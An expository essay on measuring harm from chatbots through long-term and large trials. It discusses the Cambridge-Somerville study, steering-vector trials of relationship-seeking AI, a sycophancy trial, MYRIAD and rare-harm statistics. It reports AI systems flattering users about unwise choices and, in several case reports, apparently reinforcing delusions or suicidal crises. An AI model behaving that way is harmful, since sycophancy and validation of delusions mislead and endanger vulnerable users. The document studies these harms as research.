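McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, and chance alone would produce some differences. If she made 60 comparisons and the program had no effect, she should expect about three differences to be significant at the usual 5 percent threshold, with roughly half of them favoring the treated men. Welsh and colleagues list seven significant differences, all favoring the controls. If the outcomes were unrelated, chance would produce seven or more in 60 comparisons only about 3 percent of the time, and they would rarely all favor the same group.

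The outcomes were related, however. A man who drinks heavily is more likely to lose a good job, fall ill and break the law, so a few more heavy drinkers in one group could account for most of the differences. The result for repeat offenders also leaves out men with no criminal record, and the six-year gap in age at death is based on about 24 deaths in each group. Fewer than half of the men returned the questionnaire that asked about jobs and illness.

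The groups may also have become unequal during the program. In the early 1940s, it dropped dozens of pairs to save resources. According to Gottfredson, the staff chose treated boys who needed little help, and dropped each one's partner from the control group. This can make a useless program look harmful. Suppose that 100 of the 325 boys in each group would turn out badly whatever happened. The staff drop 65 treated boys who are doing well, only 5 of whom would have turned out badly. Their 65 partners are similar but nobody selected them for doing well, and 13 of them would have turned out badly. The rates among the remaining 260 boys in each group are

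treated: (100 − 5) ÷ 260 = 36.5 percent

control: (100 − 13) ÷ 260 = 33.5 percent.

The program now appears to harm 3 boys in every 100. The real groups showed signs of such an imbalance. The remaining controls had a slight advantage on 19 of 20 characteristics measured before the program, although none of the differences was significant.

Gottfredson also reports that the staff arranged most pairs in sets, usually of eight or nine, and assigned a whole column of boys at once instead of tossing a coin for each pair. Fewer tosses make a chance imbalance between the groups more likely.

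The latest follow-up tested McCord's finding that treated men were more likely to die young. By the end of 2017, 88 percent of the participants had died. Welsh and colleagues found no significant difference between treated men and controls in how many had died, at what age or from what kind of cause. Before age 40, 18 treated men and 14 controls had died. All the participants were over 40 by 1976, so these deaths had already happened when McCord did her research. She had used 35 as the cutoff, and her result seems to have depended on that choice.

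The program may still have affected how long the men lived. At any given age, treated men died at an estimated 1.18 times the rate of controls, with a 95 percent interval from 0.98 to 1.41, which is consistent with no effect but also with substantial harm. Counting how many had died is even less informative after 72 years, because the proportions in the two groups converge as nearly everyone dies.

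When Welsh and colleagues wrote their history in 2022, nobody had published a test of whether the difference in repeat offending lasted into old age. Together, the follow-ups give strong evidence that years of friendly counseling did not prevent crime, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

Trials of AI systems have lasted weeks, which is already long enough to change some conclusions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, December 2025) reports a trial of relationship-seeking AI, which acts like a companion, for example by claiming feelings or showing personal interest in the user. The researchers wanted to vary this behavior in measured doses, as pharmacologists do with a drug.

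A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers before it chooses the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector.

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues collected thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and the other cool and formal. They adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made cool, formal ones more likely. The multiplier λ set the dose in the trial, with values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. In a separate test, 297 people perceived the chatbot as steadily warmer as λ rose.

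Written instructions can also make a chatbot warmer, but users can undo them. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, chatbots with written instructions changed their behavior by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered ones changed by less than 0.25. Without strong steering, participants in a month-long trial who dislike their version could get it to behave like another.

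Raising λ made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. As λ went from −1.5 to 1.5, scores on sycophancy tests rose from 37 to 89 percent. Some of the effects that the trial attributes to relationship-seeking may therefore come from agreement and flattery.

The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or government policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

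In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the cool versions rose by 0.19. If both trends had continued, the gap would have closed after about

4 ÷ (0.17 + 0.19) = 11 more sessions.

Nobody knows whether they would have. But a developer that compared the versions for one day would clearly have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying the warm ones. People never found the warm versions significantly more helpful.

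Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each Friday, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were finished for the week. Average sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose over the month for everyone, more steeply at higher doses. At the end of the trial, people who had used a relationship-seeking version were also nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

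The rise in sadness came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. The question may have meant something different on that Friday than on earlier ones. The result could reflect attachment that grew over the month, or just the ordinary sadness of a last day. Other signs of closeness declined, with people feeling less understood by the AI as the weeks passed.

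Testing several doses showed that engagement and attachment were highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at 1, perhaps because people found very intense warmth off-putting. A trial of only the lowest and highest doses would miss a peak like this. If average sadness were 40 with no steering, 48 at the middle dose and 42 at the highest, such a trial would find a difference of 2 points and miss one of 8. Commercial products are also heading toward the middle of the range. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their chatbot at a λ of 0.28.

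After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (a combined measure of well-being, depression and anxiety) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, which rules out all but a tiny average effect of warm rather than cool chatbots over this period. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD.

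To measure the effect of a month of use, the researchers compared these results with those of another 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. People who discussed policy every weekday had better emotional health than the single-session group, while people who discussed personal matters had about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that personal conversations with AI may be a lost opportunity rather than a direct harm.

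This comparison is much weaker than the others because participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, and people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from people who sign up for one session. The single-session study is still useful by itself because its participants were randomly assigned different versions. A month later, the version they had used once made no significant difference to their interest in AI companionship, so the effect in the longer trial probably required repeated use.

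### Three weeks of agreement

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, published in May 2026, found that people who used a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with real-life social contact than people who used a neutral one. The trial had 1,364 participants, and those who used a chatbot had four conversations a week with it, often about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship. Flattery is most likely to matter in such cases, so the effect may well be smaller for people who mainly ask for recipes.

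Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. Repeated measurements showed that this shift was already present early in the trial and lasted for all three weeks, so a shorter trial would probably have detected it. Participants' sense that the chatbot understood them changed more gradually, and rose faster with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one.

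That last result conflicts with Kirk and colleagues' finding that people felt less understood over time. The two trials used different models, and half of Kirk and colleagues' participants were debating government policy, which gives a chatbot less chance to understand them. Ibrahim and colleagues also asked participants after every conversation, while Kirk and colleagues asked once a week. We cannot tell which difference matters, so we shouldn't assume that people generally tire of an agreeable chatbot.

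The drop in social satisfaction needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The researchers planned to measure it but classed it as exploratory, and two of their main outcomes, how understood people felt by others and how open they were to being wrong, did not change. They propose that feeling understood by the AI makes people less satisfied with their relationships, which is plausible. With the neutral chatbot, people felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points on average. With the sycophantic one, the gap was only 0.13 points, and people with a narrower gap tended to be less satisfied. But low satisfaction with friends could also make a chatbot seem more understanding by comparison.

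If the explanation is right, three weeks may be too short to see the most important result. People who find their friends less satisfying might call them less often after some months, or they might readjust once the novelty wears off. Ibrahim and colleagues say they do not know whether the effects would grow or level off.

### When heavy users do worse

In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT by text or voice, and randomly assigned them to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. In the updated report, none of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence or problematic use, although the trial received wide press coverage in 2025 for suggesting that chatbots can make people lonelier. People who used the chatbot more did worse on these measures, but they had chosen how much to use it,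 so this doesn't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes.

*Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (2025), a critique of the original report, argues that the link with heavy use is no evidence of harm, because people who were already lonely may have talked to the chatbot more. Average use was also only about five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, so a large effect on anyone's social life is hard to believe.

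The general objection is right, but one argument for it is wrong because Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's initial scores. The critique gives the example of a very lonely man whose score on a loneliness scale falls from 32 to 22 while he uses the chatbot heavily. Because 22 is still high, the critique says, the analysis would link his heavy use to loneliness and leave out his improvement. But if people who start at 32 usually end at 29, the man ended 7 points lower than expected, and the analysis would treat his result as evidence linking heavy use to less loneliness.

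The critique recommends analyzing the change in each person's score instead, but this could create the opposite error. Very lonely people tend to become somewhat less lonely through regression to the mean, so if they also use the chatbot more, heavy use will appear to help.

Adjusting for initial scores still cannot rule out reverse causation. If a woman's marriage breaks down in the second week, she may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot for longer. Her score from before the trial would not reflect this. To rule it out, researchers would need to assign the amount of use at random, as the critique also recommends, for example by offering some people five minutes a day and others thirty.

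The critique says the main lesson of the trial should be that participants were, on average, less lonely at the end. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so nobody knows whether they would have become less lonely without one. The critique is more careful about safety, and acknowledges that four weeks is too short to detect entrenched dependence or a lasting loss of social contact.

### An app that seemed to help

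Longer use of AI sometimes appears to help. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot talks with users about their feelings and then suggests an activity, such as complimenting someone or going for a walk. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to wait for access.

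The students with the app reported more positive feelings, by 0.23 SD after four weeks and 0.33 SD after six. They also became less lonely and felt a stronger sense of belonging than the others. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

Researchers would have missed some of the benefits without a control group. Over the semester, students with the app stayed about level on a measure of flourishing, which covers things like purpose and good relationships, while students without it declined slightly.

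The doubts about McCord's results apply here too. A strict correction for 12 comparisons, counting the eight main measures of well-being and the four others on which the researchers found no effect, would require a p-value below about 0.004, and the smallest was 0.020. As in McCord's study, the significant results all point the same way, but the measures are related. The students were compared with a waiting list, so they may have felt better because they expected to or because they were getting attention. Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares.

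The evidence for a small benefit is therefore tentative, but it does not contradict the other trials. Cachia and colleagues compared an app with no app, whereas Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots with one another. Flourish also directs students toward other people, which might reduce loneliness more than making the chatbot a better friend.

### Measuring more than once

The right length depends on the suspected harm. Researchers who have listed the steps that could lead to a harm can add when they expect to see each one. In the quarrel example, the woman may feel surer of herself the same day, but her friend may not drift away for three months. The trial should last at least until researchers expect to see the last step that matters. If it has to stop sooner, it can test only the earlier steps.

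Measuring at several times shows whether an effect is growing or shrinking. In the invented example below, a chatbot lowers people's closeness to their friends in three ways. The numbers are differences from the control group, in points.

| Week | Fading effect | Steady effect | Growing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 12 | −1 | −3 | −6 |
| 26 | 0 | −3 | −9 |

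A trial that measured closeness only in week 4 would give the same result in all three cases. Measuring it in weeks 1 and 4 would distinguish them but would not show whether the growing effect would level off at 4 points or reach 9.

Repeated measurement also makes estimates more precise, because a person's good and bad days partly cancel out. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 and the correlation between any two of a person's scores is 0.5, the standard deviation of an average of four scores is

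20 × √((1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 4) = 15.8.

Averaging measurements taken over time improves precision as much as recruiting 60 percent more people. It works best when the effect is steady, because it would obscure an effect that is growing quickly.

Frequent questions may change how participants behave. Asking someone every week how close she feels to her friend may remind her to call. This would happen in both groups, but could make the harm smaller than it would be in ordinary life. To check for this, researchers could question a random half of the participants only at the beginning and end, and compare their results with those of the others.

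### When the model changes during the trial

A six-month trial of a model that changes as often as GPT-4o did would span two or three updates. If everyone receives them at the same time, the comparison between groups is still fair, but the result is an average over several versions of the model.

The underlying model can change during the study if researchers are studying a behavior and not a particular model. They could assign one group to a chatbot instructed to ask about the other person's point of view, and keep that instruction through every update. The control group would get the same updates without the instruction. After each update, the researchers should check that the instruction still makes a difference, because a new model might ask about the other person anyway.

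A developer that wants to know the effect of its updates can instead keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old version. Such a group can reveal harms that accumulate over several small changes. Suppose that each of five updates lowers closeness by 1 point, with a standard deviation of 20. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, each group needs about

16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² people.

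By this calculation, detecting the effect of a single update takes 16 × 20² = 6,400 people in each group, while detecting the combined effect of all five takes 16 × 4² = 256. A company that tested every update on 1,000 people could approve all five and never notice their combined effect.

Keeping people on an old version means the company has to go on running it, and users may leave if they notice that others have newer features. The comparison can also show that the updates together did harm without showing which one was responsible. The company should not withhold a fix for a serious danger, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, but it could add that fix to the old version and leave the rest unchanged.

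### After use stops

Kirk et al. and Ibrahim et al. took their final measurements when the conversations ended, which is too early to tell whether an effect is temporary or lasting. People's satisfaction with their friends might recover within days of the last flattering conversation, or they might have stopped confiding in those friends and not start again.

Stopping can also reveal harms that are invisible during use. A man who depends on an AI companion for comfort may feel fine as long as he has it. Measurements a week after he stops would show how much he misses it, and measurements three months later would show whether he has found other sources of comfort. Researchers need both, because early distress may pass quickly. In the trial that blocked access to AI, researchers kept measuring after access returned and found that the drop in loneliness was still present two weeks later.

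Researchers can randomly assign when people stop using a chatbot to separate the effects of stopping from those of time. If half of the users lose access after four weeks and the rest after twelve, researchers can compare the two groups in week 13, and again when each group has been without the chatbot for three months. The first comparison shows what differs soon after people lose access, and the second shows whether eight more weeks of use had a lasting effect.

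Following people for years need not be expensive if researchers prepare for it. Welsh and colleagues accounted for all but 18 of 506 participants after 72 years by using McCord's careful records and searching public ones. A chatbot trial could ask participants at the start for permission to send them a short yearly questionnaire and to check relevant records such as exam results.

Following people for more years can make a small effect harder to detect, because they move, marry and lose jobs for reasons unrelated to the trial, and these events add variation to the results. By the end, the chatbot being studied will also be out of use. A result from 2030 about a chatbot from 2026 would still be useful if newer chatbots took the user's side just as readily, which a developer could check by testing the old and new chatbots on the same set of quarrels.

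## Finding harm that falls on a few people

A trial can follow people for months and still miss a serious harm, because trials usually compare averages. Suppose that a chatbot brings 80 of every 100 users 5 points closer to their friends and leaves the other 20 users 20 points less close. The average effect is

0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0.

A developer who saw only this result would conclude that the chatbot makes no difference, although a fifth of its users have lost a lot.

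### What the spread of outcomes can reveal

Unequal effects usually change how widely people's scores spread. Suppose that the control group's closeness averages 56 with an SD of 20, and that the chatbot's effect on a person has nothing to do with how close she would otherwise have been. The variance, which is the square of the SD, then grows by the variance of the effects:

variance of the effects: 0.8 × 5² + 0.2 × 20² = 100

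SD with the chatbot: √(20² + 100) = 22.4.

Both groups still average 56, but the share of people scoring below 20 rises from 3.6 to 5.9 percent. Howes and Chapman (2024), in *Understanding variability*, use data from depression trials to show that the spread of scores affects how many extreme results a study contains. They warn that comparing only averages can miss important effects and subgroups.

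The change in spread is hard to detect. In this example, a trial would need about 630 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of finding it. Mills, Higgins and colleagues (*Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects*, 2021) found in simulations that single trials have little chance of detecting unequal effects this way unless they are very large. Combining several trials works better.

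Unequal effects can also narrow the spread. Mills and colleagues reanalyzed a trial that offered 297 people with depression either online therapy or a place on a waiting list. Four months later, the SD of depression scores was 11.2 with therapy and 13.5 without it. The therapy had helped the most depressed people most, which drew the scores together. When the researchers adjusted for initial depression, most of the difference in spread disappeared.

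A wider spread of outcomes is a good reason to look for people who were harmed, but an unchanged or narrower spread is only weak evidence that no one was. A chatbot could narrow the spread while harming people, for example by helping those who would have done badly and hurting those who would have done well.

### Counting people who get worse

A more direct method is to count the people who deteriorate, meaning they get worse on a measured outcome, whatever the cause. Estimates for psychotherapy usually range from 3 to 10 percent. *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services* cites a rate of 8.2 percent among more than 6,000 American clients, and a survey of over 14,000 patients of Britain's National Health Service in which just over 5 percent reported lasting bad effects.

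The share of clients who get worse during therapy can't show how many were harmed by it without a control group, though people often quote it that way. Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, combined 40 randomized trials and estimated that 6 percent of young people deteriorated with therapy, compared with 13 percent in the control groups. *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* combined 18 studies and found that deterioration was 61 percent less likely with therapy than without it. A clinic that saw 6 percent of its young clients get worse might blame its therapists, even though they had probably prevented more deterioration than they caused.

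But a lower overall rate does not prove that therapy harmed nobody. About 6 of every 100 young people in therapy deteriorated. Perhaps all 6 would have deteriorated anyway and therapy protected 7 others, or perhaps therapy harmed all 6 and protected 13 others. Both possibilities produce the same rates, so a trial that observes each person only with or only without therapy cannot distinguish them.

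The figures for young people are also indirect. Few trials reported how many participants got better or worse, so Cuijpers and colleagues estimated the rates from averages and standard deviations, assuming that scores followed a bell curve. This works well when outcomes vary smoothly from person to person. But if therapy badly hurt a small group, their scores would cluster at one end of the distribution, and the assumed curve would not show that cluster.

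### When a worse score means a real change

Scores also change because measurement is imprecise. Someone may answer the same questionnaire differently on two days even though their mood hasn't changed. *Clinical Significance* (Jacobson and Truax, 1991) proposed a reliable change index to judge whether a change is larger than this imprecision would normally produce.

The index depends on the questionnaire's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)* (2025) gives the standard error of the difference between two scores for people who have not really changed:

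SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability).

With an SD of 5 and a reliability of 0.85, this is

5 × 1.414 × 0.387 = 2.74 points.

About 95 percent of people whose distress hasn't changed will have two scores that differ by less than 1.96 × 2.74 = 5.4 points. A 4-point rise in a woman's distress score may therefore be noise, but an 8-point rise probably isn't.

This threshold misses many smaller changes that are real. *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy* criticizes the 6 percent figure of Cuijpers and colleagues for this reason. It works backward from their results to the bell curve of changes that would produce them. Measured in standard errors, the average young person in therapy improved by 2.23, and the changes had an SD of 2.70. Noise contributes a variance of 1, so the SD of the real changes is

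√(2.70² − 1) = 2.51.

On a curve with this average and SD, 19 percent of young people in therapy got worse. The same method gives 36 percent for the control groups.

The critique is right that the usual threshold undercounts deterioration, but its figure includes people who got worse by too little for anyone to notice. Therapy looks better than no therapy by either count. Researchers comparing two versions of a chatbot should choose a threshold before the trial and use it for both groups.

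Even with a strict threshold, noise will make about 2.5 percent of people who have not changed appear to have reliably deteriorated. In a trial with 10,000 people in each group, that is about 250 false cases per group, enough to hide a harm that affects 10 people. Outcomes with less noise, such as hospital admission, are much better for finding rare harm.

### How many people must be exposed

The number needed to harm tells us how many people must be exposed for one more person to be harmed than in the comparison group. If 3 percent of people deteriorate with a chatbot and 2 percent without it, the number is

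1 ÷ (0.03 − 0.02) = 100.

A low number needed to harm means that harm is common. In their trial of relationship-seeking AI, Kirk and colleagues estimated one more dependent user for every 23 people exposed. When a treatment prevents bad outcomes, the same calculation gives the number needed to treat. With the deterioration rates Cuijpers and colleagues estimated, that number is 1 ÷ (0.13 − 0.06), so about 14 young people must receive therapy for one fewer to deteriorate.

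The number of people exposed matters as much as the number needed to harm. A clinic with 500 clients a year would probably never notice if a treatment harmed one person in 1,000. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million users would harm 100,000 of them.

The number needed to harm, like the rates used to calculate it, is a net figure. If a chatbot pushes 3 people in every 1,000 into a crisis and keeps 2 others out of one, the net increase is 1 person in 1,000. The number needed to harm is therefore 1,000, even though the chatbot harms 3 people in every 1,000.

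### Choosing in advance whom to look at

Researchers can look for harm in a particular group if they have reason to think that group is at risk. A characteristic that changes a treatment's effect is called a moderator. Initial distress appeared to be one in the Oxford trial of debriefing after road accidents.

Mills and colleagues estimate that testing a moderator takes about four times as many people as testing an average effect of similar size. If researchers split a trial into two equal subgroups, the estimate from each has twice the variance of the full trial's estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again, so the trial must be four times as large to be equally precise. If the difference between the subgroups is only half as large as the average effect, the trial must be 16 times as large.

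As with outcomes, researchers who test many moderators will find some by chance, so they should choose one or two before they see the data. For a chatbot that takes the user's side, a good choice might be whether the user already suspects that others are against them.

### The MYRIAD trial

A large British trial of mindfulness training shows how much uncertainty can remain even with thousands of participants. The training teaches people to notice their thoughts, feelings and surroundings with curiosity instead of judgment. By the mid-2010s, many schools hoped it would protect pupils' mental health, and several small studies had encouraging results.

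*Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial called My Resilience in Adolescence, or MYRIAD, which included 8,376 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 13, at 84 schools. The researchers randomly assigned whole schools either to add a ten-lesson mindfulness course or to continue their usual teaching about emotions and relationships. Pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another, so by a standard formula the trial was only about as informative as one that assigned 3,000 pupils individually.

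A year later, the average effect on the risk of depression was 0.005 SD, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.06. The effects on well-being and on emotional and behavioral problems were almost as small. These results rule out any important average benefit or harm compared with the usual lessons.

The researchers measured 28 secondary outcomes, both right after the course and a year later. Pupils who had the course did slightly worse on five of them, including hyperactivity, panic and emotional problems as rated by teachers. If the course had no effect, about 3 of the 56 tests would be significant by chance, with one or two pointing toward harm. The trial found 6 significant results, all pointing toward harm. But the measures overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the course made pupils worse.

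*School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence* (Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues, 2022) then examined whether the course had affected some pupils differently. It used a statistical model to sort pupils into low-risk and high-risk groups based on their initial mental health, other personal characteristics and schools. About 27 percent were at high risk. A year after the course, high-risk pupils who had taken it scored 1.47 points higher on a 60-point depression scale (interval 0.37 to 2.57) than high-risk pupils who had not, and reported slightly lower well-being.

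The average for all pupils had hidden this. It was only 0.1 points higher with the course, so the average effect on the low-risk pupils must have been roughly

(0.1 − 0.27 × 1.47) ÷ 0.73 = −0.4 points,

a very small improvement.

Kuyken and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation. Mindfulness asks people to pay attention to unpleasant thoughts and feelings, which could make things worse for a troubled 12-year-old who gets little help dealing with them. Some pupils did complain that the lessons made them notice difficult thoughts.

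The statistical evidence is weaker than the explanation. Montero-Marin and colleagues did not correct for the large number of tests they ran, and they acknowledge finding no more significant results than chance would produce. The 1.47-point difference is also small, about 0.12 SD, and they do not consider it clinically relevant. But it is an average, so it could mean that every high-risk pupil got worse by about a point and a half, or that one in ten got worse by 15 points and the rest did not change.

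*Adolescents' trajectories of mental health in the MYRIAD trial* (Guzman Holst, Skripkauskaite and colleagues, 2025) grouped pupils by how their scores changed over the year. Depending on the outcome, between 2 and 16 percent followed a path of increasing problems. Pupils who had the mindfulness course were no more likely than others to be on such a path. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers required each path to include at least 100 pupils. The analysis covered more than 7,000 pupils, so it could not have picked out a separate pattern of severe harm in 1 percent of them.

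In the latest follow-up, *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training*, published in November 2026, Jones, Ball and colleagues report that the small negative effects seen after one year had "washed out" after two. But the pandemic disrupted data collection, and the researchers reached only 42 percent of pupils in the larger of the trial's two waves. They also compared all pupils who had the course with all who had not, so their result does not show whether the high-risk pupils recovered. They accept that small effects on subgroups remain possible.

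Missing pupils are a particular problem when harm is concentrated in a few people. Kuyken and colleagues still had data for 87 percent of pupils at one year, but the missing pupils had been more depressed at the start than those who remained. A chatbot trial could lose its most distressed users in the same way.

MYRIAD shows that a precise average effect close to zero is compatible with small harm to a quarter of the participants. It does not establish that the course harmed vulnerable pupils, but it gives researchers a specific moderator to test in a new trial.

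### Why ordinary trials miss the rarest harms

The number of people a trial needs rises quickly as the harm gets rarer. If p₁ and p₂ are the risks in the two groups, a trial needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group. The factor 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. To tell 3 percent from 2 percent, the calculation is

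7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.01² = about 3,800.

| Risk without the chatbot | Risk with it | Number needed to harm | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 3 percent | 100 | 3,800 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.2 percent | 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 0.01 percent | 0.02 percent | 10,000 | 235,000 |

In each row, the chatbot raises the risk by at least half. But the trial of relationship-seeking AI had 2,028 people in total, too few to detect even the increase in the first row. All of MYRIAD's pupils would be too few to detect the increase in the second.

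A trial in which nobody is seriously harmed doesn't rule out a rare harm. If none of 1,000 users has a psychotic episode, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of people observed. Trials also tend to exclude people in crisis, so the risk among all users could be even higher.

Large developers could easily assign a million users at random to two versions of a chatbot, but they would see only what users type, and someone admitted to a hospital may stop typing. Ordinary product tests therefore measure outcomes too poorly to detect the rarest harms, and ordinary trials, which measure outcomes well, include too few people. To find these harms, researchers have to start with the people who were harmed.

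### When a few cases are enough

A single case is usually weak evidence, because the person might have become ill anyway. But Lilienfeld, who proposed the criteria for harmful therapies, gave weight to case reports when an otherwise rare event repeatedly appeared soon after a treatment began.

The reasoning depends on how many cases coincidence would produce. Suppose that 10,000 people start a treatment, and that an event normally happens to 1 person in 10,000 each year. The number expected in the first week is

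10,000 × (1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 52 = 0.02.

Three cases in that week would be very hard to dismiss as coincidence. But if the event normally happens to 5 percent of people a year, about 10 cases should occur in the first week by chance, so three would not be evidence of harm.

Recovered-memory therapy is one of Lilienfeld's examples. In the 1980s and 1990s, some therapists believed their clients' problems came from childhood abuse they had forgotten. They used hypnosis, guided imagery and leading questions to bring the memories back. Many clients came to remember abuse they had never recalled before, and some accused their parents.

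Childhood abuse is common, so an accusation alone was not unusual. But some clients reported much rarer memories, such as memories of satanic rituals or of events in their first year of life, which adults can't normally remember. Such memories hardly ever appear without this kind of therapy, and they appeared in the clients of many different therapists. This is strong evidence that the therapy could create false memories.

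The clients often got worse too. A review of 30 compensation claims in Washington State found that 3 of the clients had been suicidal before they first recovered a memory, and 20 were afterward. People who claim compensation are not typical clients, and the review had no control group. But regression to the mean should have made these clients look better over time.

Facilitated communication shows why timing can still mislead. Soon after helpers took up the method, dozens of typed messages suddenly accused relatives of abuse. Real victims who had just gained a way to communicate would also have made accusations at that point. The cases showed that something serious was happening, but it took the tests with hidden pictures to show that the helpers were writing the messages.

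### Delusions, mania and suicidal crises linked to chatbots

Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people who developed delusions or became manic (abnormally energetic, sleepless and reckless) or suicidal during long periods of chatbot use. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes several cases. A 16-year-old in California died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. A man with earlier diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder died in a confrontation with police after ChatGPT claimed to be a woman OpenAI had killed. In August 2025, a 56-year-old man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT appeared to support his belief that she was poisoning him.

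Lilienfeld's rule is harder to apply here than to a therapy with a few thousand clients. Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness each year, which is close to common estimates. Among 800 million chatbot users, the number of new cases would be

800 million × 25 ÷ 100,000 = 200,000 a year,

or nearly 4,000 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. Many of these people would have used a chatbot shortly before they became ill, and some would have delusions about it. Delusions have long borrowed from the technology of the day, including radio and television.

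The strongest evidence therefore comes from cases with details that are hard to explain as coincidence. In a 2025 case report, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her, "You're not crazy." She recovered in the hospital with medication, but three months later she became psychotic again after returning to heavy chatbot use.

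In drug safety, a symptom that goes away when a patient stops a drug and returns when the patient restarts it is good evidence that the drug is responsible. But this woman had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted a prescribed stimulant before she relapsed, and lack of sleep had contributed to the first episode. The chatbot's words make it likely that it strengthened her delusion, but they cannot show whether she would have become psychotic without it.

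### Records, complaints and weekly rates

Health records can reveal cases that never reach a newspaper or journal. Danish researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots, and judged that chatbot use might have had harmful consequences for 38 of them. The most common problem was worsening delusions. The researchers also found patients who seemed to benefit, for example by using a chatbot for company.

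Thirty-eight patients is about 1 in 1,400, but this is not an estimate of how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients. Clinicians may not ask about chatbots or write down the answer, so the search probably missed cases. In the cases it found, the chatbot may not have caused the deterioration. The study also didn't cover people who never saw a psychiatrist.

Complaints are also useful because relatives can make them. A parent who notices that her son no longer sleeps can report it even if he thinks the chatbot is the only one who understands him. By late 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission had received at least seven complaints that ChatGPT had caused delusions, paranoia or other serious crises. But news coverage can increase complaints without any increase in harm, and few people know where to complain.

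Companies can count warning signs among all their users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be

0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000 people

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people.

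These numbers show how many people a chatbot's behavior in a crisis could affect, not how many crises it caused. About 5 percent of American adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so many users would be suicidal in any given week whatever ChatGPT did. False alarms also matter at such low rates, as they do when researchers search transcripts for warning signs. The same person may appear in many weeks, so adding up the weekly figures would not give a yearly total.

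The rates would be more informative if OpenAI compared them between users randomly assigned to different versions of ChatGPT. Detecting a rise from 0.07 to 0.08 percent would take about 1.2 million users in each group, which is feasible for a company of OpenAI's size. Even then, a version that made people less willing to mention suicidal thoughts would look safer than it was.

### Ill people also use chatbots

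A simple comparison of heavy and light users could make a harmless chatbot look dangerous. Suppose that 4 percent of heavy users and 1 percent of light users already have a psychotic illness, that 20 percent of people with such an illness enter a hospital each year, and that almost nobody else does. The yearly admission rates would be

heavy users: 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.8 percent

light users: 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2 percent.

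Heavy users would be four times as likely to be admitted even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each person with herself. They could check whether a patient is more likely to enter a hospital in the weeks after heavy chatbot use than in her other weeks. This controls for lasting differences between people, such as a long-standing diagnosis, but the result could still reflect reverse causation. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep less and spend the night talking to a chatbot, so the heavy use would come before the admission without having caused it.

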